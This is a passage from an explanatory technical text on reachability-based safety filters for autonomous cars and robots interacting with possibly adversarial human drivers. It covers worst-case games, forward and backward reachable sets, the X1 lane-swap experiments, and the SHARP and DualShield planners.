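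The braking game from the previous section has no such end. In that game, the robot could lower the closing speed by up to 2 in each step and the human could raise it by up to 1. Suppose the human can now raise it by up to 2. If both sides brake fully, a closing speed of 2 stays at 2 − 2 + 2 = 2, so the gap shrinks by 2 metres in every step. From a closing speed of 1, it shrinks by 1 metre in every step. The table shows the gap that the robot must exceed, starting from a closing speed of 2.

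| Steps ahead | Human adds up to 1 | Human adds up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | 2 m |
| 5 | 1 m | 10 m |
| 20 | 1 m | 40 m |

If the closing speed is 1 or 2, the human can eventually force a collision from any gap, so only states with a closing speed of zero remain safe. To stay in them, the robot has to brake fully in every step, because with any weaker braking the human can create a closing speed that the robot can never remove.

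Robot and human are equally strong in this version, so equal braking strength alone does not keep the unsafe region bounded, and speed limits matter too. Leung and colleagues compute the tube for an unlimited horizon when neither the human car's controls nor its maximum speed exceed the robot's. Under these conditions, they expect a human who starts far enough away never to catch the robot. The conference version, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks*, mentions only the condition on controls.

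A chase along a narrow road shows why the maximum speed belongs in the condition. The robot drives at 15 metres per second, and a human driver approaches from behind at 20. Both can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared up to 30 metres per second, and the robot has no room to move aside. If both accelerate fully, the human gains 20.8 metres before both reach top speed and then stops gaining, so a robot with a bigger lead stays safe however long the chase lasts. If the human's car can reach 31 metres per second, it keeps gaining one metre every second after both reach top speed. The robot then needs a lead of 27 metres to be safe for ten seconds and 77 metres to be safe for a minute, and no lead is enough if the chase has no time limit.

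When the human's car is more capable, Leung and colleagues advise computing the tube over a horizon that suits the interaction, so the guarantee holds only for that long. With a ten-second horizon, a positive V rules out a collision in the next ten seconds, but the robot may still end up in a state where a collision in the eleventh is unavoidable. Even when the two cars are equally capable, Leung and colleagues extend the horizon until the tube appears to stop growing, but do not prove that it has stopped.

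The stronger side is not always obvious, because one player may be faster and the other more manoeuvrable, as in the homicidal chauffeur game. In *Prying Pedestrian Surveillance-Evasion* (2024), a more manoeuvrable pursuer tries to keep an evader within detection range. The outcome depends only on speed, and the evader can escape, by driving in a straight line, if and only if it is faster than the pursuer.

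*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) sets up a game in which the robot and the human each have an advantage. The human moves at a constant speed of 1 and has the higher maximum turn rate, while the robot can choose any speed from 0.1 to 1. A standard grid-based solver produced severe numerical artefacts in this game, which the paper attributes to the unequal control authority. A designer who assumes unequal control authority may therefore get a less accurate V as well as a larger unsafe region.

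### Everywhere the human could be

A simpler way to plan for the worst case uses the human's forward reachable set, which contains every state the human could be in after a given time. The planner computes this set for each moment of its plan and accepts only trajectories that stay outside it. Leung and colleagues call this approach open-loop because the plan doesn't account for what the robot will later see the human do, whereas the backward reachable tube is closed-loop.

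The car-following example shows how much the two methods can differ. Suppose the human can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the robot can brake at 6, and there is no delay. The table gives the gap needed to rule out a collision within a given time, first for a robot that commits to a steady 20 metres per second and then for one that may brake as soon as the human does.

| Seconds ahead | Robot commits to its speed | Robot may react |
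|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 m | 1 m |
| 2 | 16 m | 4 m |
| 3 | 35 m | 8 m |
| 5 | 75 m | 8.3 m |
| 10 | 175 m | 8.3 m |

A forward planner can choose to slow the robot down, so it does not need a gap of 75 metres. With a gap of 30 metres and a five-second horizon, it must choose a trajectory that covers no more than 55 metres, when driving at a steady speed would cover 100. It has to plan to slow down even if the car ahead is moving normally, because the set includes the possibility of an emergency stop.

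The forward set also spreads sideways. A car that can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared could be 2 metres to either side after one second and 8 metres after two, which is more than two lanes. The human can't swerve left, swerve right and brake all at once, but a forward planner must keep clear of all three outcomes because it chooses its whole trajectory before it can observe which one happens.

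Sometimes the forward sets of the surrounding cars leave the robot no acceptable trajectory. Suppose the robot is travelling at 20 metres per second, with one human-driven car 30 metres ahead and another 30 metres behind, both at the same speed. The front car can brake at 8 m/s², and the rear car can accelerate at 3 m/s². After about 3.4 seconds, the rear edge of the front car's forward set meets the front edge of the rear car's, and the two sets cover the whole lane. A planner that looks further ahead than this finds no acceptable plan, even though the spacing is ordinary in traffic.

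According to Leung and colleagues, engineers deal with this by keeping the horizon short and recomputing the set often. But a short horizon misses some of the danger and so makes the robot less cautious, as the first row of the table shows. A gap of 5 metres passes a one-second check at steady speed, but the robot can no longer avoid a collision if the human does the worst, because it needs 8.3 metres even if it brakes at once.

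The backward tube avoids the growth because the calculation includes the robot's reaction. If the human swerves towards the robot, the robot can swerve too. *DualShield* uses the backward calculation for the same reason, and describes its guarantees as tighter than those of many forward methods. The tube is harder to compute because it depends on the joint state of both vehicles, while the forward set depends only on the human's.

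Forward sets remain useful when the robot cannot react to a human because it cannot see them. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) studies a robot trying to overtake a slow truck on an undivided road while the truck blocks its view of oncoming traffic. Earlier methods required the robot to avoid the entire forward set of any car that might be hidden. Zhang and Fisac split the encounter into two games. In the first, the other car is hidden, and its driver can see the robot but the robot cannot respond. In the second, the car has come into view, and the two play the closed-loop game of the previous section. The hidden driver can win only by reaching, while still unseen, a state from which the robot cannot escape.

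Their planner therefore checks whether, at each point of its path, the robot could still evade a car that came into view there. It may let the robot edge out behind the truck to get a better view, provided the robot can still pull back. A planner that avoided the full forward set might never begin to overtake. But Zhang and Fisac play this game against only one hidden car at a time. For any others, the robot still avoids the full forward set.

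In the university lecture *Decision-Making & Control for Safe Interactive Autonomy*, Leung (2024) sorts safety methods by whether they assume the other agent follows a fixed course or reacts. The full forward set guards against every fixed course, while standard Hamilton-Jacobi reachability guards against every reactive policy.

### Where the danger lies around two cars

Leung and colleagues computed the unsafe region for a two-car model with seven state variables and plotted slices of it. Each slice fixes the headings and speeds and shows which relative positions are unsafe.

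When the two cars are parallel and travelling at similar speeds, the region is shaped like a pear because, as Leung and colleagues explain, the robot can swerve its front out of the way faster than its rear. The region is also wide, whereas two identical vehicles pointing the same way needed no extra room. This is because the human in the seven-number model can change the curvature of its path instantly and the robot cannot, so the robot always copies the human's turns a little late. Leung and colleagues gave the human this advantage partly out of caution and partly to limit the number of state variables.

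If the robot is the faster car, the unsafe region extends behind the human's car, where the robot may be unable to stop if the human brakes abruptly. For example, if the robot is travelling at 20 metres per second and the human at 15, and both can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the robot needs a gap of about 14.6 metres, the difference between their stopping distances. At equal speeds it needs no gap. If the human is faster, the unsafe region is in front of the human's car, because the human may catch up before the robot can get out of the way.

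Because the pear-shaped unsafe region is wide, the robot can swerve away from a human who has done nothing dangerous. In one simulation by Leung and colleagues, the human stayed in lane but slightly off-centre towards the robot. This position was close enough to the edge of the unsafe region to trigger the robot's safety controller, and the robot swerved away.

### A wall or a third car

The tube for two cars assumes open space around them. If a concrete wall runs along the road, swerving to avoid the human's car may send the robot into the wall. Leung and colleagues compute a second unsafe region for the robot and the wall, with no opponent, since the wall does not move. The faster the robot approaches the wall, the farther away it must start to turn. They keep the two calculations separate because a joint one would take too long, even if done in advance.

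A state can be safe from each threat separately but not from both together. Suppose the human is on the robot's left and the wall is on its right. The invented figures below give the minimum distance, in metres, that each robot action guarantees.

| Robot's action | Distance to human, worst case | Distance to wall | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve right | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Keep straight | −1 | 1 | −1 |
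| Brake in lane | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The robot can keep 1 metre from the human by swerving, and 1 metre from the wall by going straight or braking. Each calculation on its own therefore reports a safe state, but no single action is safe from both. If $a(u)$ and $b(u)$ stand for the two distances that action $u$ guarantees, then in general

$$\max_u \min\{a(u), b(u)\} \le \min\{\max_u a(u),\ \max_u b(u)\}.$$

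The right-hand side is 1 here, and the left-hand side, which is what matters to the robot, is −0.5.

Researchers use the term "leaky corner" for the set of states that look safe in every separate calculation but are unsafe in the joint one. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, write that finding leaky corners without redoing the whole calculation remains an open problem. Their robots all try to avoid one another, so the conflict does not depend on a hostile human. *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (2019) gives an example with three unmanned aircraft. Two are placed so that they can stay safe from each other only by turning right. When the third is added, two of the pairwise safety constraints conflict because no speeds and turn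 rates within the aircraft's limits satisfy both.

Adding a second hostile driver can leave a robot car with no safe states. Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021), in *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, place a robot between two human-driven cars in a single lane. The robot's acceleration can range from −2 to 2 and each human's from −1.5 to 1.5, so the robot can accelerate and brake harder than either human. They find a safe set when only the leading driver is hostile, but the set is empty when the following driver is hostile too.

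Their equations explain why the robot's extra strength does not help. Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be the accelerations of the leader, the robot and the follower. The gap in front of the robot changes with acceleration $u_1 - u_2$ and the gap behind it with acceleration $u_2 - u_3$. The total room available to the robot is the sum of the two gaps, which changes with acceleration

$$(u_1 - u_2) + (u_2 - u_3) = u_1 - u_3 .$$

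The robot's own action cancels out, so it cannot change the total room. If the leader brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared and the follower accelerates at the same rate, the total room shrinks at an accelerating rate of 3 metres per second squared. If the cars start at equal speeds with 60 metres of total room, the room is gone in about 6.3 seconds, and the robot can choose only which car to hit. Because the model has no speed limits, the two cars can eventually close any starting distance. The model also has only one lane, so it excludes lane changes, which might save the robot if the next lane is clear.

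When no safe action exists, the maximin rule still ranks the unsafe ones, but the ranking depends on how the designer scores a collision. Leung and colleagues scored collisions by how deeply the outlines of the two cars would overlap, which is a poor measure of injury. They suggest using a measure of severity instead, such as kinetic energy, so that a robot with no safe action would choose a slow impact or a glancing blow.

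### Does a hostile human make driving impossible?

Critics of assuming the full worst case object that ordinary driving includes many states in which another driver could force a crash. Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) tested this objection in *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios*. They used recordings of 15 real encounters between two cars at a roundabout without signals, and treated one car in each pair as the robot. Both cars repeated their recorded actions until the other car entered the robot's backward reachable tube. The software then classified the encounter as unsafe, and a safety controller took over.

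The software classified all 15 encounters as unsafe, although all 15 had ended safely. In one of them, the controller stopped the robot even though the human was already yielding and came to a halt 6 metres away. Fifteen roundabout encounters are a small sample, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, and roundabouts bring cars unusually close together. Still, a robot that intervened every time would be hard to use there.

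The tube may have been correct in these cases, since a driver entering a roundabout often could force a collision, but these 15 drivers did not want to. Solving the same game more accurately would not remove such interventions, because they come from the assumption about what the human is willing to do.

Defenders of backward reachability reply that critics are often thinking of the forward set, and that a robot that can react needs much less room. The car-following example supports them. Over ten seconds, the robot needs a gap of 175 metres if it commits to its speed, but only 8.3 metres if it may brake, or 18.3 metres if it brakes after a half-second delay. At 72 km/h, a car covers 18.3 metres in less than a second, so planning for the worst case is quite practical in this example.

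Reacting helps the robot much less when it has nowhere to go. On a narrow two-lane road, an oncoming driver can steer into the robot's lane, and the robot may not have time to reverse or room to swerve. Stopping doesn't help either, because the driver can hit a stationary car. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) concludes that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision is "neither meaningful nor possible". It takes this view from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which aims only to ensure that the robot never causes a crash. Tian and colleagues accept that closed-loop reaction makes the tube less cautious, but they still consider the full version impractical for self-driving cars.

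Most of the remaining caution comes from the actions allowed to the human, so researchers look for defensible ways to allow fewer. Each reduction lets the robot treat more states as safe, but leaves it unprotected against drivers who do what the designer ruled out. Suppose the designer assumes braking of at most 8 metres per second squared, and the robot, with its half-second delay, follows at 19 metres, just over the 18.3 it needs. If the driver ahead then brakes at 10, the robot hits the stationary car at about 7 metres per second (26 km/h), even though V was positive when the braking began.

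## How does a robot use the safe set on the road, and what did tests show?

Solving the game can take days, so a computer works out V in advance and stores it as a table. Looking up a value takes almost no time, and the robot does this for its current state many times a second. The robot's usual planner still chooses where to drive, and a safety filter between the planner and the wheels changes the commands only when V gets close to zero. To leave room for error, designers usually have the filter step in once V falls to a small positive number ε, called the safety buffer.

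### Two ways to intervene

The simpler kind of filter switches from the planner to the best evasive action against a worst-case human once V reaches ε, and returns control to the planner when V is back above ε. The best evasive action is often extreme, such as full steering or full braking, so the robot may swerve violently when a small correction would have been enough. Leung and colleagues also object that a switching filter discards the planner's goals entirely. In a lane change, for example, the planner may edge the robot towards the other car to show what it is about to do.

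They prefer to keep the usual controller running and restrict its choices. When V is at or below ε, the robot may take any action in the set

$$\mathcal{U}_R(x) = \{\,u_R : \min_{u_H}\ \nabla V\cdot f(x,u_R,u_H) \ge 0\,\}.$$

These are the actions that do not let V fall, however the human responds. The controller then picks the one that best fits the planner's trajectory.

Suppose a human-driven car is alongside and, if the robot drives straight on, the worst human response lowers V at 0.3 metres per second. Turning away at the robot's maximum of 1 radian per second adds 1 metre per second to V's rate of change, and gentler turns add proportionally less. A switching filter applies the maximum turn, so V rises by at least 0.7 metres per second. The restriction allows any turn rate from 0.3 to 1 radian per second. If the planner's command is to go straight, the robot turns at 0.3 radians per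 second, which is just enough to stop V from falling.

Leung and colleagues say that the set often contains more than the best evasive action. In theory this is true only if the cars are at their closest now, as in the example. If the closest approach is still to come, then with an unlimited horizon even the best evasion can only hold V constant, so an exact V would allow only one action unless several were equally good.

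### Swapping lanes with a full-size car

Leung and colleagues tested both filters on X1, a research car at Stanford University that weighs almost two tonnes and has electronically controlled steering, brakes and throttle. X1 and a human-driven car start side by side and must swap lanes within a limited time and distance, as cars do when one is joining a motorway and the other is leaving it. The task suits a test of safety filters because the cars must come close to each other. The team reduced the average speed from about 28 metres per second in the original version of the task to about 8 (29 km/h).

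X1's planner uses a probabilistic model of the human driver and produces a new trajectory about three times a second. At 8 metres per second, X1 covers about 2.7 metres between updates, so the planner alone cannot respond to a sudden swerve. A faster controller therefore issues 100 commands a second to follow the trajectory. It uses model predictive control, which means it plans roughly the next two seconds of steering, acceleration and braking, carries out the first command and then plans again. The filter adds a constraint to this calculation when V is at or below 0.05 metres.

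The controller uses some shortcuts to produce a command every hundredth of a second. It replaces the set of permitted actions with a linear approximation, which may include actions that let V fall. As a precaution, Leung and colleagues apply the constraint to the next three commands, although in theory constraining only the next one would be enough. They also let the controller violate the constraint at a heavy penalty, so that the calculation always has a solution. The theorem about V doesn't cover these shortcuts.

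The seven state variables in the model behind V are the human car's relative position (two numbers) and relative heading, the human's speed, and the robot's forward speed, sideways speed and turn rate. The robot's part of the model includes tyre forces and friction limits, while the human simply chooses a turn rate and an acceleration. The calculation used a grid of 13×13×9×9×9×9×9 points, or about 10 million states, and took about 70 hours on an eight-core desktop processor. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* gives about 16 hours for a grid of the same size on a slightly faster processor. The software estimates V between neighbouring grid points, which are 2.5 metres apart lengthwise and 0.83 metres apart sideways, much more than the 5-centimetre buffer.

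In most of the experiments, X1 drove on a real test track while a person, for safety, steered a simulated car with a joystick. X1's software received the simulated car's exact position and speed. The person drove carelessly on purpose, swerving towards X1 without looking out for it. Leung and colleagues compared three controllers: one that only followed the planner's trajectory, one that added the restriction, and one that switched to the best evasion.

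They scored safety by how far V fell below zero and for how long. They scored efficiency by the g-forces on the car, since hard braking and sharp turns are uncomfortable for passengers.

| Controller | Response when the human swerved in | Safety | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking only | None | Lowest, and varied with what the human did | Highest |
| Restriction | Swerved or braked as far as necessary | Almost as high as switching | Almost as high as tracking only |
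| Switching | Braked hard and swerved far out of its lane | Highest | Lowest |

The restriction therefore made the drive much smoother with little loss of safety. But the safety scores are based on V, not on the actual distance between the cars, so any error in the model behind V also affects the scores.

The team then replaced the virtual car with a real one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car. It carried a mast so that X1's lidars, which measure distance with laser light, could detect it. X1 now had to estimate the other car's position and speed from imperfect measurements. The average speed was about 4 metres per second, close to the small car's limit with its mast in a crosswind. When the small car nudged towards X1, X1 swerved gently out of the way. Leung and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they did not test two full-size cars together.

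### Why did V fall below zero?

According to the theory, V cannot fall below zero if it starts above zero and the robot takes the best evasive action in time. But in the experiments with both the virtual car and the small real car, V fell below zero with all three controllers, including the switching one.

Leung and colleagues trace the failure mainly to the steering. They calculated V as if the robot could set its front wheels to any angle instantly. X1's wheels can turn 18 degrees to either side, at no more than about 20 degrees per second. Turning them from full left to full right takes nearly two seconds (about one in the conference version). Turning them from straight ahead to full left or right takes 0.9 seconds, during which the car travels about 7 metres at test speed. Some states had a positive V only because the calculation allowed a swerve that X1 could not perform.

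The model also overestimated the human's agility by letting them change the curvature of their path instantly. This makes some safe states look unsafe, which leaves the robot less room to drive and could make the filter intervene unnecessarily in ordinary driving. This error doesn't cancel out the overestimate of the robot's agility, which makes some unsafe states look safe. That invalidates the guarantee, and the filter could intervene too late in an emergency.

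A negative V meant that a worst-case human could force a collision, not that the cars had collided. The joystick driver was careless but did not follow the worst-case strategy, so X1 could still avoid a crash even though it had lost its guarantee.

Enlarging the buffer so that the robot starts to steer earlier doesn't work, as Leung and colleagues explain. In one experiment, V dropped from about 0.5 to −0.3 metres within a few tenths of a second. If the drop took 0.3 seconds at a steady rate, V fell from 0.05 metres to zero in about 0.02 seconds. X1's wheels can turn less than half a degree in that time.

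A buffer above 0.5 metres might give the steering time to catch up, but V is only about 0.5 when the cars start side by side at 8 metres per second. The filter would therefore intervene from the start and push the robot out of its lane, even if the human was driving carefully, and X1 could never complete the lane swap.

The better remedy is to correct the model by including how fast the steering can turn. Leung and colleagues suggest adding one variable for the robot's steering and another for how quickly the human's turn rate changes. With nine grid points for each, the grid would be 81 times as large, and they doubt the calculation would be feasible without a more efficient method. They also suspect the coarse grid caused part of the error.

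### A wall and a curving car

In some of the faster experiments, the restricted controller made X1 swerve smoothly but completely out of its lane. This was harmless on an empty test track. To see what would happen on a road with a concrete barrier, Leung and colleagues simulated a wall along the road's edge and compared two ways of avoiding it.

One way to account for the wall used the separate value function for the robot and the wall, and restricted the robot's actions when that value became small. The robot did not react to the wall until the last moment, when it braked almost to a stop and then steered as hard as it could. The other way put the wall into the controller's two-second plan, as a limit on how far the robot could move sideways at each point, and the robot steered smoothly back onto the road. Without the wall in the calculation, the robot drove off one side of the road and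 then overshot the other.

The value function caused the abrupt braking because it is computed on the assumption that the robot will take extreme action when necessary, so a state counts as safe as long as an extreme action would still avoid a collision. This is useful with a human driver, whose next move is unknown. With a fixed obstacle such as a wall, the controller can plan the whole manoeuvre in advance and spread the steering over it. Leung and colleagues therefore recommend the direct method for fixed obstacles, although it doesn't guarantee safety beyond the two-second plan.

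They then tried the direct method on the human's car. At every step, the controller assumed that the human would keep the same speed and heading, and it planned to stay clear of that straight path. The human instead curved into the robot's lane. The controller updated its prediction 100 times a second, but each prediction was still a straight line that underestimated how far the human would come across. By the time the limits were tight enough, the robot could no longer avoid the collision. When the controller used the restriction based on V for the human and the direct method for the wall, the robot avoided both in the same encounter. This single simulated encounter was designed to defeat the constant-velocity prediction, but it shows that frequent updates do not make up for considering only one possible future.

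### Planning ahead for the filter

X1's planner did not know that the filter existed. It could choose a trajectory that looked efficient, only for the filter to interrupt it with a swerve. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, which stands for Shielding-Aware Robust Planning, include the filter's interventions in the planner's own calculation. Let $\pi$ be the rule by which the planner proposes an action in each state, and let $\ell$ be the cost of one time step, such as lost time or discomfort. Their planner solves

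$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \ell(x_k,u_k)\Big]\qquad\text{with}\qquad u_k = \text{filter}\big(x_k,\ \pi(x_k)\big).$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value over what the human may do. Because of the condition on the right, the planner adds up the costs of the actions the robot will actually carry out, after the filter has checked them.

Suppose a robot is behind a slower car and can overtake now or wait. In this invented example, the penalty for overtaking is 10 if nothing goes wrong and 60 if the human drifts across and the filter has to intervene. The penalty for waiting is 12. A planner that doesn't account for the filter compares 10 with 12 and overtakes. If the human has a 10% chance of drifting across, a planner that accounts for the filter calculates an expected penalty for overtaking of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15, so it waits. If the chance is only 2%, the expected penalty is 11,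 and it overtakes.

The filter stays on in both cases. If the planner gets the probability wrong, the trip is slower or less comfortable, but the robot's worst-case protection does not depend on that estimate. This answers much of the earlier objection to expected-value planning.

Hu and colleagues estimate what the human will do by assuming that drivers usually choose actions that serve some goal, such as staying in the left or the right lane at 30 metres per second. The robot watches the human's actions and updates its belief about the goal. It then builds a tree of possible futures with at most 70 nodes, favouring futures that differ from one another, since these lead to different interventions. Each calculation takes about 60 milliseconds on average, well within the 0.2-second time step. The tree only approximates the filter, but this doesn't weaken the protection because the real filter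 checks every command before the robot carries it out.

Their filter also handles the road edge differently from X1's. The model has only four state variables, so the unsafe set can include both colliding with the human and leaving the road. A single calculation then covers both dangers, so it doesn't miss states from which the robot can avoid either one alone but not both.

Hu and colleagues simulated an overtaking manoeuvre and an intersection 50 times each, using recorded human trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They compared their planner, SHARP, with one that used the same filter and predictions but planned without accounting for the filter, and instead applied a penalty for coming close to the human. On average, SHARP performed at least 16% better in every scenario, and it triggered the filter less often in the overtaking test.

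A recorded driver cannot react to the robot, so Hu and colleagues ran another 50 overtaking simulations with a computer-controlled driver. This driver adjusted speed to the traffic, with a reaction time of one second, and changed lanes at random. SHARP again did better than the comparison planner, although SHARP's model assumes that the human ignores the robot. SHARP also assumes that the robot can observe the human's position and past actions exactly, which X1 could do only with the virtual car.

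### Using V in both the planner and the filter

*DualShield* instead uses V directly in its planner, which does not predict when the filter will intervene. The planner is a diffusion model, which starts with random sequences of steering and acceleration and refines them step by step into a usable plan. At each step it generates 2,000 candidate sequences, gives more weight to those with better scores, and moves towards their weighted average. Every predicted state in which V is negative lowers a sequence's score, so the planner tends to avoid unsafe states, but it may still choose a plan that enters one if the rest of the plan scores well enough.

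The filter then checks the first action of the plan. It requires that, under the worst human response,

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \ge -\alpha(V),$$

where $\alpha$ is a function that is zero at V = 0 and increases with V. For example, if $\alpha(V)$ equals V per second, V may fall at 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre, but only at 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres. V can then approach zero but never reach it. X1's restriction did nothing while V was above the buffer and then prohibited any fall at all. This condition tightens gradually, so it usually leaves the robot a choice of actions and can start to correct its course earlier.

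The test was a simulated U-turn, at one-quarter scale, into a lane with two other cars. The robot's planner predicted that both cars would keep a constant velocity, but each followed one of three patterns chosen at random. A cooperative driver yielded to the robot, an oblivious one drove on regardless, and an adversarial one accelerated as hard as possible to get ahead. Each method had 100 trials, ten in each of ten random set-ups.

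The test included three other planners. Model-based diffusion works like DualShield's planner but uses only a penalty for getting close to obstacles and has no filter. Nonlinear model predictive control treats the obstacles as constraints on a single optimised trajectory. DualGuard-MPPI uses the same V as DualShield, but it generates plans by randomly changing its current one and has a switching filter.

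| Method | Completed U-turns | Collisions | Time to complete | Average jerk | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based diffusion | 90% | 10% | 4.3 s | 3.10 m/s³ | 0.41 s |
| Nonlinear model predictive control | 0% | 0% | – | 0.10 m/s³ | 0.38 s |
| DualGuard-MPPI | 80% | 0% | 7.39 s | 6.40 m/s³ | 0.24 s |
| DualShield | 100% | 0% | 4.7 s | 2.78 m/s³ | 0.78 s |

Jerk measures how abruptly acceleration changes, so a lower number means a smoother ride. The planner in the second row avoided every collision but never completed the turn, so collision rate alone is not enough to judge a planner. DualShield was slightly slower than the diffusion planner without V, but it had no collisions. Its ride was also much smoother than DualGuard-MPPI's, which agrees with the results from X1. However, the two methods use different planners as well as different filters, so the switching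 filter may not be the only cause of the difference.

The main practical problem is speed. DualShield takes 0.78 seconds to compute each step, nearly eight times the 0.1 seconds between actions in the simulation, so it would be too slow for a real car. The paper attributes the delay to the software's many lookups of V, and proposes running more of the work in parallel on graphics processors.

The 0% collision rate is also weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. Even if all 100 trials were independent, zero collisions would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The adversarial driver only accelerated and did not steer into the robot, as a worst-case opponent might. The calculation of V covers just one second and assumes that the human can turn at no more than 10 degrees per second, while the robot can turn at 60. As on X1, if no action satisfies the filter's constraint,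 the filter may violate it at a heavy penalty.

The simulated robot follows the same equations of motion as the model used to compute V, so it can change its turn rate instantly. The mismatch that invalidated X1's guarantee therefore could not occur in this test, and a real car with slow steering might not do as well.

### A robot and a person face to face

Limiting how fast V may fall can also help a robot indoors. Hu, Siu and Chen (2026), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework for Efficient and Safe Indoor Planar Robot*, build this limit into a planner that searches possible next states and discards any that are dangerous according to V. They compared a version that discards only states inside the unsafe region with one that discards states where V is falling too fast.

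In the first simulation, a person walks straight towards the robot at 0.8 metres per second and never reacts to it. The version that checked only the unsafe region failed in all five runs because it began to turn too late. The version that limited the fall of V succeeded in all five and began its detour when the person was still about 3.5 metres away. A third planner, which treated the person as a stationary obstacle and updated the person's position each time it planned, also failed in every run.

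With an exact V and continuous control, a robot just outside the unsafe region would still have had time to escape. But this planner checks states up to half a second apart, and the person walks 40 centimetres in half a second. The planner also has no separate evasive action to fall back on. These limitations probably contributed to the failures.

Responding earlier can slow the robot down. In a second simulation, the robot had to weave back and forth across a line of walking people. Both versions that used V succeeded in all five runs, but the one that limited V's fall took 39.9 seconds on average, compared with 31.2 for the other. The planner that treated people as stationary succeeded only once. The simulated people kept walking straight ahead whatever the robot did. However, the group also tested its planner on a physical robot among moving people and reports that it was safer and more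 efficient than the alternatives there too.

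## What if the human is also trying to avoid a collision?

The filters on X1 and in DualShield let the robot drive normally most of the time, but their value function is still based on a human who would steer into the robot given the chance. None of the 15 drivers at the roundabout behaved that way. Inala and colleagues instead assume the cautious human from the lane-change table, who applies the maximin rule to their own choices.

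### The human's objective

A plan, written $\vec u_H$, is a sequence of future steering and acceleration commands. The human in this model chooses

$$\vec u_H^{\,*} \in \arg\max_{\vec u_H}\ \min_{\vec u_R}\ \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_t ,$$

where $\vec u_R$ can be any sequence of robot actions from the set $\hat U_R$, the actions that the human anticipates. The number $r_t$ is the human's reward at step $t$, for instance for getting closer to home, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The "min" finds the anticipated robot behaviour that would be worst for a given plan, and the "max" picks the plan whose worst case is best. The human carries out only the first action of that plan, sees what the robot does and then plans again.

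Inala and colleagues assume that the human's reward in any unsafe state is minus infinity. Discounting doesn't change this, because −∞ multiplied by any positive number is still −∞. A crash a minute from now is therefore as bad as a crash now, and no amount of saved time can outweigh either. The reward can otherwise be anything, so the robot doesn't need to know whether the driver is in a hurry, rude or lost.

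Real people don't solve optimisation problems at the wheel, and Inala, Ma and colleagues accept in *Safe Human-Interactive Control Modulo Fault*, another version of the paper, that it is a strong assumption that the human drives optimally. They need only assume that the human picks some plan whose worst case is better than −∞. This means the driver needs a way through a junction that can't end in a crash if the robot does something the driver anticipated, even if it isn't the best way.

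### What the robot can count on

The robot cannot observe which of its actions the human anticipates or how hard the human is prepared to brake, so the designer supplies a small amount of information about each.

The designer picks a backup action for the robot, such as braking gradually in a straight line, and assumes that the human always allows for it. The designer also picks a set of backup actions for the human, such as braking at no less than some minimum rate while steering in any direction. If the human has no plan that guarantees safety, they take some action from this set, but the robot does not know which one.

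An assumption is needed about a human who has no safe plan, because this can easily happen. Suppose a driver on a two-way road thinks the robot might swerve across the centre line. Hardly any plan is safe against that, and if none is, every plan has a worst case of −∞ and the formula ranks them all equal, including ramming the robot. *Safe Human-Interactive Control Modulo Fault* assumes only that the human considers at least one action in the backup set, which doesn't settle what the human does in this case. In the other version of the paper, Inala and colleagues assume that the human then takes a backup action.

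The designer may get both sets wrong, so it matters which errors are safe. According to Inala and colleagues, the designer can always assume that the human anticipates fewer robot actions, and has a larger backup set, than is really the case. Both assumptions make the robot more cautious because they add to the human behaviour it must allow for. A human who anticipates few robot actions will regard more plans as safe, including some that leave little room, and a larger backup set gives the robot more human actions to check.

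### A robot braking in front of a human

Suppose a robot is driving ahead of a human in a single lane, both at 2 metres per step. The robot's backup action reduces its speed by 1 in each step, and the human's backup actions reduce theirs by between 0.5 and 1. In each step, a car first moves a distance equal to its current speed, and then its speed changes. The gap in the table starts at 3 metres.

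| After step | Robot's speed | Human's speed, lightest braking | Gap, lightest braking | Gap, hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The robot travels 3 metres before it stops and the human travels at most 5, so the gap shrinks by at most 2 metres. If contact counts as a collision, any gap above 2 metres is enough to avoid one.

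No gap is large enough if the human is free to accelerate, because the human can keep coming after the robot stops. Even a human who holds a speed of 2 metres per step will cover a 100-metre gap in 50 steps. The robot's protection here depends entirely on the minimum braking required of the human. If the designer lowers that minimum from 0.5 to 0.25, the robot needs a gap of 6 metres, and at 0.1 it needs 18 metres.

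The same example shows why it is cautious to assume that the human anticipates little. If the robot braked by 2 instead of 1, it would stop after 2 metres and the gap would shrink by 3. A human who allows for such hard braking will stay more than 3 metres back, but one who expects only gradual braking may follow at 2.5 metres. If the robot assumed that the human would always stay more than 3 metres back, it could brake hard when the gap was only 2.5 metres and be hit.

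The human can brake later than the robot. With a gap of 10 metres, the human can hold a speed of 2 for three more steps and still stop in time with the lightest braking. The model allows this because the human has a safe plan at every point.

### Checking one step ahead

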